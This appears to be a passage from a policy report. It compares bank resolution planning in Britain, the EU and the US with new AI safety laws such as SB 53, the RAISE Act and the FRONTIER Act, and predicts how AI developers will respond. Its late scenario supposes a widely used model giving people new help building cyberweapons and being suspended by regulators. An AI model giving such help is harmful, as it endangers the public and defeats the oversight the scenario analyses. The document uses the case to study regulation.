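Banks also fixed many of the milder problems. Nationwide and NatWest fixed all of theirs, and Virgin Money UK reduced its number from four to one. In 2024 Barclays still had two problems that dated from 2022. It had not shown that it could value its assets quickly enough, and it had not described its restructuring options in enough detail to prove they were realistic. The Bank of England also found that some of Barclays's service contracts lacked terms to keep the services going in a resolution.

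Publishing banks' failings probably helped, since few directors want to explain the same one twice. But British rules also make a named senior executive responsible for each bank's resolution assessment, and the Bank of England can order changes if persuasion fails. The findings do not separate the effects of these pressures, and Barclays's record suggests that publication alone does not guarantee that a bank will fix a problem quickly.

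The grades also depend on how closely the Bank of England examines the banks. In 2022 it relied on what the banks told it and did not test their capabilities. For 2024 it checked some capabilities more closely, such as whether a bank could quickly bring in independent valuers and update its funding forecasts, and found new problems. It reported a weakness in Lloyds' valuations, for example, after reporting none in 2022.

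The third assessment is tougher. Smith (2026), in *Preparations for the third Resolvability Assessment Framework (RAF) assessment*, sets out a chain of timed exercises. Ruth Smith runs the Bank of England's resolution directorate. The main steps are:

1. The Bank of England picks a date that is not the end of a month, and the bank has 48 hours to supply data on every debt that it might bail in.
2. The bank has two weeks to list and rank its options for restructuring after the bail-in.
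3. The Bank of England chooses one or more of the harder options and gives the bank four weeks to write a detailed plan for carrying them out.
4. The bank has one week to draft a contract that would keep services running between a business it is selling and the rest of the group.
5. The bank has four weeks to revise its estimate of how much debt the authorities would have to write down.

The banks know about the exercise months in advance and can use their own crisis scenarios, provided these are at least as severe as the Bank of England's 2025 stress test. But they do not know which restructuring option the Bank of England will choose, and a mistake in one step can cause errors in the next. This makes the exercise closer to a real resolution than testing each model separately. The exercise also concentrates on restructuring, where Barclays and Standard Chartered had unfinished work.

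The Bank of England will publish the results on June 10, 2027. In a July 2026 speech, *Testing times require time for testing*, Smith (2026) warned that banks with persistent problems might face reviews by outside experts. But the fourth assessment will not start before 2029–30, and the Bank of England (2026) has raised the threshold for banks to publish their assessments from £50 billion to £100 billion of retail deposits. Britain is therefore making its tests more demanding but less frequent, and exempting more banks from public reporting.

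Apart from ring-fencing and new holding companies, most of the changes reported in these assessments are to banks' capabilities. HSBC and Standard Chartered improved their liquidity analysis, but the Bank of England did not report that either had moved or sold a business in response to its findings.

### The European Union's assessments

In the EU, a bank writes a recovery plan for saving itself, and the authorities write the resolution plan for its failure. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, writes the resolution plans for the largest banks in the euro area. In 2025 it was responsible for 115 banks. If they failed, it planned to resolve 92 of them and let the other 23, mostly smaller or specialized, go into liquidation.

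Banks still do much of the planning. They write playbooks for a bail-in or a sale, analyze which businesses they could separate, and assess their own readiness. Binder expected the plans to be poor blueprints but thought preparing them could reveal obstacles to resolution. This requires the bank and the authority to examine the group together, whoever writes the final version.

The Single Resolution Board's *Resolvability of Banking Union banks* (2026) reports that banks made progress between 2023 and 2025 in all seven areas it assesses. They improved most in liquidity, data and separability, the areas that had been weakest. In May 2026 the Board (2026) reported that every bank had met its target for loss-absorbing capital and debt, the European counterpart of TLAC.

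Most of the remaining gaps are in areas where the board has recently issued more demanding guidance, such as valuation, separability and communication. Valuation is particularly important because the authorities must estimate a bank's losses before they can decide how much debt to cancel. Past crises showed that collecting valuation data on demand was not good enough, so the board now wants banks to store it permanently and update it regularly. That experience should concern the FDIC, whose proposed premium discount would reward banks for assembling data with four weeks' notice.

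The board is giving banks until 2027 to show they can transfer businesses and until 2030 to meet its expectations on valuation. It will generally not take corrective action in the meantime. This avoids the unfairness that Gould saw in the early American rounds. But 2030 is 16 years after the EU adopted its resolution law, and a bank could fail before then.

The board has its own five-grade scale, and the worst two grades can lead to a formal procedure for removing obstacles. It gives each bank its results privately and publishes them only in aggregate. Outsiders can see that separability improved overall, but unlike in Britain, they cannot check whether a particular bank fixed a particular fault. The published assessment also does not count the subsidiaries banks closed or the businesses they moved, so it is mainly evidence about capabilities.

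Until recently, the board judged banks mostly by reading the evidence they submitted. Starting with the 2026 planning cycle, it wants testing to become the main method. It planned 214 tests at 78 banks for 2026, or nearly three per bank, and more than 260 in each of the next two years. One 2025 test required banks to produce a detailed liquidity report on each of five consecutive business days. A bank that gathers its figures by hand might manage one such report but struggle to produce one every day.

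The banks run most of these tests themselves. The board encourages but does not require them to bring in independent observers. A bank may therefore design a test it expects to pass, although the board sets the main topics and sees the results. According to the Single Resolution Board's *SRB 2025 Annual Report stresses progress on crisis readiness*, the board also began on-site inspections in 2025, which let it check for itself.

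### Comparing the incentives

The American column below covers the 165(d) plans.

| | United States | Switzerland | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the plan | The bank | FINMA writes the global plan, and the bank writes the Swiss emergency plan | The Bank of England | The Single Resolution Board |
| Who can reject the plan or the bank's preparations | The Federal Reserve and the FDIC, acting jointly | FINMA | The Bank of England | The Single Resolution Board |
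| What the bank can gain or lose | Tighter requirements, limits on growth and eventually a forced sale | A capital rebate until 2022, and possible surcharges since 2023 | Its reputation, with legal orders as a last resort | Closer monitoring and more tests, then a formal procedure |
| What the authority tests | Selected capabilities, with more planned for 2027 | Preparations and operational capabilities, reviewed every year | Timed exercises that build on one another | Two or three exercises a year, mostly run by the bank |

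The clearest structural changes followed specific demands backed by consequences. British banks separated their retail business because a statute required it, and JPMorgan Chase listed its new intermediate company among its improvements after regulators rejected its plan. Swiss banks had both a legal deadline and a possible reward. Assessment and testing seem to have improved capabilities, such as forecasting liquidity, more than they changed structure. This makes sense because a test can expose a slow data system, but moving a business into another company is expensive, and managers may resist it unless the law requires it or they face a large penalty.

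Who writes the plan seems to matter less. Authorities write the main plans in all three European systems, yet Swiss and British banks reorganized substantially, as did American banks that write their own. An American bank may learn more about itself by writing its plan, but European banks do much of the same analysis for their playbooks and self-assessments.

These comparisons are only suggestive, because there are four systems and one of them had just two large banks. The countries also had different reasons to act. UBS and Credit Suisse were so large compared with the Swiss economy that Switzerland would probably have pushed them to restructure even without a rebate. All four systems follow standards from the Financial Stability Board, so some changes might have happened under any of them. The largest banks also answer to several regulators. Barclays, Deutsche Bank and UBS all file resolution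 plans in the United States too, and a contract that one of them rewrites for the Federal Reserve may also improve its grade at home.

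## What the record predicts for AI contingency plans required by law

Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the most powerful AI models to publish their plans for preventing and handling disasters. New York will do the same from January 2027, and members of Congress have proposed going further. These plans cover dangerous models rather than insolvent companies, so they are only loosely comparable to living wills. But legislators are again making companies plan for an event that has not happened yet, and the bank plans offer 14 years of evidence about how companies respond.

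### What AI developers have to write

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU code of practice | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act | Pending in the House | Leaked in October 2026 |
| Main documents | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | The same | A safety framework, and a report before each model goes on sale | A safety framework, and a report on each new model | Outside evaluators' assessments of the developer and its models |
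| Who reads them | The public and state officials | The public and a new office in the state's financial regulator | The EU's AI Office | The public, the Commerce Department and outside verifiers | The Commerce Department, if evaluators find an imminent risk |
| Who can reject them | Nobody | Nobody under the act itself, but the office can write rules | The European Commission, if the developer has broken the AI Act | A verifier can call the framework inadequate | Nobody |
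| Who can force a change | The attorney general can seek fines | The office and the attorney general each enforce parts of the act | The Commission can recall a model | Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent risk | A court can block a model if Commerce asks it to |
| Who tests the models | The developer | The developer | The developer, and the Commission can demand access | The developer, with outside assessments of the largest companies | Outside evaluators |

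California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, implement and publish a "frontier AI framework", according to CalMatters. The framework explains how the developer checks whether a model could cause a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and tries to prevent one. AGORA's *California SB 53* adds that the state's Office of Emergency Services must set up channels for reporting serious incidents. Developers have 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours if the danger is imminent, and a violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*.

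New York's framework is identical to California's, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is the regulator. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks, and gives that office broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Most of the detailed demands on banks came from guidance and feedback letters, not the Dodd-Frank Act itself, so New York's office could also ask for much more than the text of the RAISE Act suggests.

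In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a developer that signs must adopt a framework and notify the European Commission's AI Office. It must also send the office a report before it puts a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. If a model's risks become unacceptable, the developer should restrict or withdraw it under the code. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

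The main bill in Congress is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor. It would require much the same framework as California does, but a new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. Each large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. That review would work as follows:

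1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its assessment to the developer and the Commerce Department, with any corrections it recommends.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. The developer sends Commerce a summary, including the opinion, within 30 days of receiving the assessment.

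This is much faster than the review of a living will, which can take a year. But the bill leaves Commerce to decide by regulation when the developer must carry out the corrections. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the framework requirements, but Commerce would have no equivalent of the bank regulators' power to limit a company's growth until it fixes its plan.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce would have a stronger power and could suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer could ask the department for a quick hearing, but it could not go to court until the order became final, except on constitutional grounds.

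Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has circulated a weaker draft, which Politico published in October 2026. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the developers they evaluate could pay them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. To block a model, Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to its judgment.

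Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, explaining that the draft leaves out some of what the company would like to see in law. Anthropic has promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

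### Proposals that come closer to a living will

None of these laws and bills requires a developer to write a plan for winding itself down, or to show that it could withdraw a model that millions of people use. The closest proposals are for emergency planning. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which draws on China's work on AI safety standards, suggests that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would cross a threshold, and what they would do next. Banks write similar triggers and playbooks for the days before a bankruptcy.

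Some AI companies are making contingency plans that no law requires. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the industry was preparing for worst cases. A company may be franker in a private plan than in a published one, but no regulator can check the private plan or make the company improve it.

### Frameworks that nobody can reject will stay vague

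By the end of 2028, the frameworks that developers publish under SB 53 and the RAISE Act will probably contain few new promises that outsiders can check, such as a deadline for switching off a dangerous model. This prediction will be wrong if most large developers add several such promises without being prompted by a new rule or an enforcement case.

The bank record provides moderate evidence that specific criteria and rejections change companies more than a filing requirement alone. Banks filed thousands of pages in the early rounds, yet Bright and colleagues found no simplification between the 2014 and 2015 plans. The clearest structural changes came after regulators issued specific criteria and rejected five plans in 2016. But this sequence happened only once, and the banks might just have needed a few years to reorganize.

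AI developers also have a reason to be vague that banks did not have. A living will binds nobody, whereas a developer must implement its framework. If a developer commits in its framework to switching off a dangerous model within four hours and takes six, California could seek a fine. The state would have a much harder case if the developer had committed only to acting promptly.

Publicity could push developers the other way, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks. Many British banks fixed faults after the Bank of England made them public. But the Bank of England wrote those findings, while developers describe their own preparations under SB 53.

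### Specific demands with penalties will get results

If a regulator names a specific fault in a developer's preparations and can restrict the developer's business, most developers will fix the fault by the next full review. This prediction is wrong if half or more of such faults remain at that review.

The banks' record supports this prediction most strongly. All four banks with weak derivatives models had repaired them by the next review. JPMorgan Chase set up its intermediate holding company and support agreement after regulators rejected its plan, and Wells Fargo got its restrictions lifted in only four months. The banks usually received both detail and a threat, so it is harder to tell which mattered more. American Express may provide a test, since Comptroller Gould considers the letter it received in 2026 threatening but vague.

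The effect on AI developers could be weaker than on banks. Bank supervisors deal with the same companies all year and can refuse them mergers or new businesses, so banks have many reasons to cooperate. An AI regulator with only one drastic power may hesitate to use it over an ordinary fault, and developers would know that. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it allows suspension orders only when a catastrophe is imminent. New York's office might do better if it uses its rulemaking power to turn general duties into specific ones.

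### Developers will first improve what officials can count

Banks cut their legal entities by about 15 percent after they had to start filing plans, but the number of material entities hardly fell. This is weak evidence that counting causes change, because dormant companies were the easiest to close and banks might have started with them even if nobody had been counting.

AI regulators will find it easy to count incident reports and check whether they arrived on time. The FRONTIER Act would generally give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the EU sets deadlines of two and five days for some serious incidents. Within two years of the first outside assessments under any such law, most large developers will probably file more than 90 percent of their reports on time, but fewer than half will have shown an assessor that they can withdraw their main model by a set deadline.

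A good reporting record might not mean much, because a developer can improve its figures by counting fewer events as incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a "critical" incident still has no settled definition. Regulators could partly guard against undercounting by checking a sample of the events that a developer chose not to report.

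### Good preparations will take several rounds

The large banks took about five years to satisfy the regulators, who then found new weaknesses in every cycle until 2026. This is strong evidence that companies need repeated feedback, but weaker evidence about how long they need, because the regulators caused some of the delay by changing their instructions.

AI developers could go through rounds of assessment faster than banks did. Banks took five years to produce acceptable plans, and in that much time a very large developer would receive at least ten assessments under the FRONTIER Act. If the bill passes, most of these developers will probably have at least one serious weakness at their first assessment, and at least half will probably not have fully fixed it after the fifth, about two years later. This prediction will be wrong if most of them have nothing left to fix within a year.

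A quick pass would need some checking, however, because the developer chooses and hires the verifier. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects self-certified evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete to be cheap and undemanding. The FRONTIER Act's licenses should reduce this problem, because a verifier can lose its license for missing a serious weakness, but the developer would still be the verifier's customer.

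Developers may also never reach the settled state that banks did, because a developer may replace its main model within months, while a bank's payment business changes slowly. The bill requires a new report within seven days if a verifier decides that a model's new abilities mean an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. A developer could therefore pass one assessment and fail the next without neglecting anything.

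### Outside numbers will change conduct more than narratives

The main evidence from banks is JPMorgan Chase's decision not to lend more of its cash in September 2019, which Jamie Dimon blamed partly on estimates of the liquidity the bank would need in resolution. No narrative chapter of a resolution plan had such a visible effect on a bank's daily business. But stress tests may explain much of the decision, so the evidence is only suggestive.

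AI frameworks also contain thresholds, but under both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses them. Banks calculated their own liquidity estimates, but regulators defined what those estimates had to include. If a regulator sets a number, such as the share of customers that a backup service must be able to handle, AI developers will probably buy computing capacity or delay a release to meet it. If developers set the number themselves, they will sometimes change it when it would delay an important model.

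The FRONTIER Act would make this checkable, because a developer would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a significant change to its framework. The prediction is wrong if developers follow their own thresholds as reliably as those set by outsiders, even when doing so delays a major release.

Numerical requirements set by regulators can also do harm. The liquidity that banks had to hold for resolution may have worsened the 2019 cash shortage, and an AI regulator could base a threshold on the wrong measure. A developer required to keep servers idle for a backup service would also have fewer for customers or safety research.

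### Requirements will shrink under a government that dislikes them

If Congress passes an AI planning law and an administration opposed to it later takes office, the agencies will probably let developers file less, let them file less often, or exempt some companies within two years, but Congress will keep the basic duty. This prediction would be wrong if the agencies left the rules unchanged for those two years or if Congress repealed the duty.

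The record gives fairly strong support for expecting the details of a planning requirement to change. The FDIC stopped collecting most resolution plans from insured depository institutions in 2018, adopted a stricter rule under different leadership in 2024, and proposed a much lighter one in 2026. The requirement in Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act survived, though Congress narrowed it in 2018. But some of the requirements were eased because banks had improved, and easing requirements for AI developers might be justified if they improve too.

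The RAISE Act seems to have lost its audit requirement before it took effect. In December 2025, the act still required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The privacy association IAPP describes independent audits as the main feature that distinguishes Illinois's SB 315 from the California and New York laws, so the final version of the RAISE Act evidently lacks the requirement. An executive order also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

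The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the size threshold for covering a company, but not lower it. It would also stop states from imposing new duties on the same subjects. When American regulators relaxed their demands on banks, foreign regulators kept testing the international banks. If federal officials relaxed their demands on AI developers, the states could not impose new duties in response, though the EU still could.

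Some supporters of strong rules would accept an expiry date. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wants minimum federal standards and independent checks that developers meet them, but its plan would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. If the Dodd-Frank Act had contained the same clause, the living-will requirement would, without renewal, have expired in July 2019, about a year and a half after the largest banks first satisfied the regulators.

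### Withdrawing a widely used model

The difference between having a written plan and being able to carry it out would be clearest if a developer had to withdraw a model quickly. Suppose a developer's main model answers 100 million requests a day for hospitals, payroll companies, programmers and others. At 5 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Secretary finds that the model is giving people new help in building cyberweapons, suspends it under the FRONTIER Act, and gives the company 24 hours to comply.

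In the narrative version, the company has 20 well-written pages explaining that if it withdrew its main model, it would promptly notify customers, move them to an older model and cooperate with the authorities. On Friday night, the staff discover that the servers set aside for the older model can handle only a fifth of the requests. Two cloud companies also sell access to the main model, and only their engineers can switch off those copies. The standard contract promises customers 60 days' notice. A hospital calls to report that its drug-ordering system has stopped working. One copy of the model is still running on Saturday evening.

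In the capability version, the company has prepared four things:

- **A timed drill.** Once a year, an outside assessor picks a day and a region, and the company moves all requests there to a backup. The assessor records when the last copy of the main model stops answering. Because the Secretary could also restrict a model only for certain users or purposes, the drill includes cutting off one group while the others keep working.
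- **Contracts that permit withdrawal.** The company can suspend the model at once if a regulator orders it to, and its cloud partners must switch off their copies within an hour. Customers who run vital services must keep another way of doing the work.
- **A fallback service.** The company keeps an older model ready to run. A compressed or retrained copy of the main model would not do, because the order would normally cover that too.
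- **Money set aside.** The company has enough cash to keep operating while its main product is off the market.

Even a well-prepared company would struggle to serve all its customers at first. Suppose the older model can immediately handle 20 million requests a day, and the company needs 12 hours to load it onto the servers the main model was using. Customers would normally send 50 million requests in those 12 hours, but the older model could answer only 10 million. The company therefore needs a list, agreed in advance, of who gets served first, which would put the hospital near the top and the programmers further down.

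The amount of money a company would need depends on how long the order lasts. Suppose its main model earns $40 million a day, the fallback would earn $15 million, and the company spends $35 million a day on computing and staff. It would lose $20 million a day on the fallback, or $900 million over a 45-day provisional order. A 90-day final order after that would bring the total to $2.7 billion. This estimate resembles that of the liquidity a bank's subsidiaries would need after the parent's bankruptcy, and it could be just as wrong if customers left faster than expected.

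Without a reserve, the company would have a strong reason to resist an emergency order. The bill's civil penalty for breaking one is up to $10 million a day for each violation, but complying would cost this company $25 million a day in revenue. The threat of prison for anyone who willfully breaks the order would probably do more than the fine to make the company comply.

When a bank fails, the FDIC can take over and run it. No public body is prepared to run an AI developer's servers, so the developer's own staff would have to carry out the withdrawal and keep the fallback working, perhaps while the company was running out of money. The reserve therefore matters more than it would if a receiver could step in. Withdrawal drills are also more likely to lag behind reporting. The FDIC wants to test banks' data partly because it would have to use the data itself, a reason Commerce would not have.

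Once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, no preparation would help, because the developer cannot take back the copies people have. The useful plan is one for deciding whether to release the weights at all. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this, since releasing weights can count as a substantial change that requires a new public report.

Poor preparation could protect a developer under Anthropic's draft. The court would have to consider how much a blocking order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. If a hospital using the model had no backup, that would be a good argument for leaving a dangerous model on. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A developer could become harder to stop by letting its customers grow more dependent on its model,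 much as a bank could once count on a rescue because its failure would do so much damage. A duty to prepare for a model's withdrawal would weaken the argument for leaving it on.

### How much planning the law should require

The strongest argument for light duties is that nobody yet knows which plans would be useful. The think tank Brookings describes SB 53 as a way to start with transparency and gather evidence for later rules. Regulators lacked such evidence when they introduced living wills for banks. They asked for long documents, changed their instructions and then found banks' plans deficient under standards they had not published. AI changes faster than banking, so a detailed rule could make developers prepare for dangers that their next models no longer pose. Incident reports take little work and might show what a better rule should cover.

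Light duties also avoid overburdening companies that pose less danger. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the FRONTIER Act, notes that under the act, only the top tier of developers would have a licensed verifier judge whether their safety practices are adequate. Other large developers would need only an audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Smaller banks had good reason to complain about requirements that regulators designed for JPMorgan Chase, and these tiers would avoid repeating that mistake.

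Supporters of strong duties can answer that banks took years to become ready even with regulators pressing them. If developers start only after a disaster, they may have no time for several rounds of feedback. Developers also have too little reason to pay for enough preparation on their own, because much of the harm would fall on people who never used the model. If Congress stops states from acting, a weak federal law could be hard to fix. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues in Hashim's article that a law overriding many state rules should at least be able to evolve.

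A strong law can still be weak in practice if the regulator is too small. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposed federal framework that would require a government center to test each model before release. The center could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the center did not finish testing by a deadline. The FDIC similarly had too few people to read the IDI plans. Requiring more documents would make such a shortage worse.

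The bank record therefore supports asking AI developers for shorter plans and more evidence that the plans work. A yearly withdrawal drill would be a good first requirement, because an assessor can time it and most of the preparation would be useful whatever went wrong with the model. Regulators should publish the test and the passing time at least a year ahead to avoid the unfairness of 2016. They could bar a developer that failed from releasing its next model until it passed. That penalty would be much easier to use than a forced breakup, and it would affect developers within months because they release new models often.
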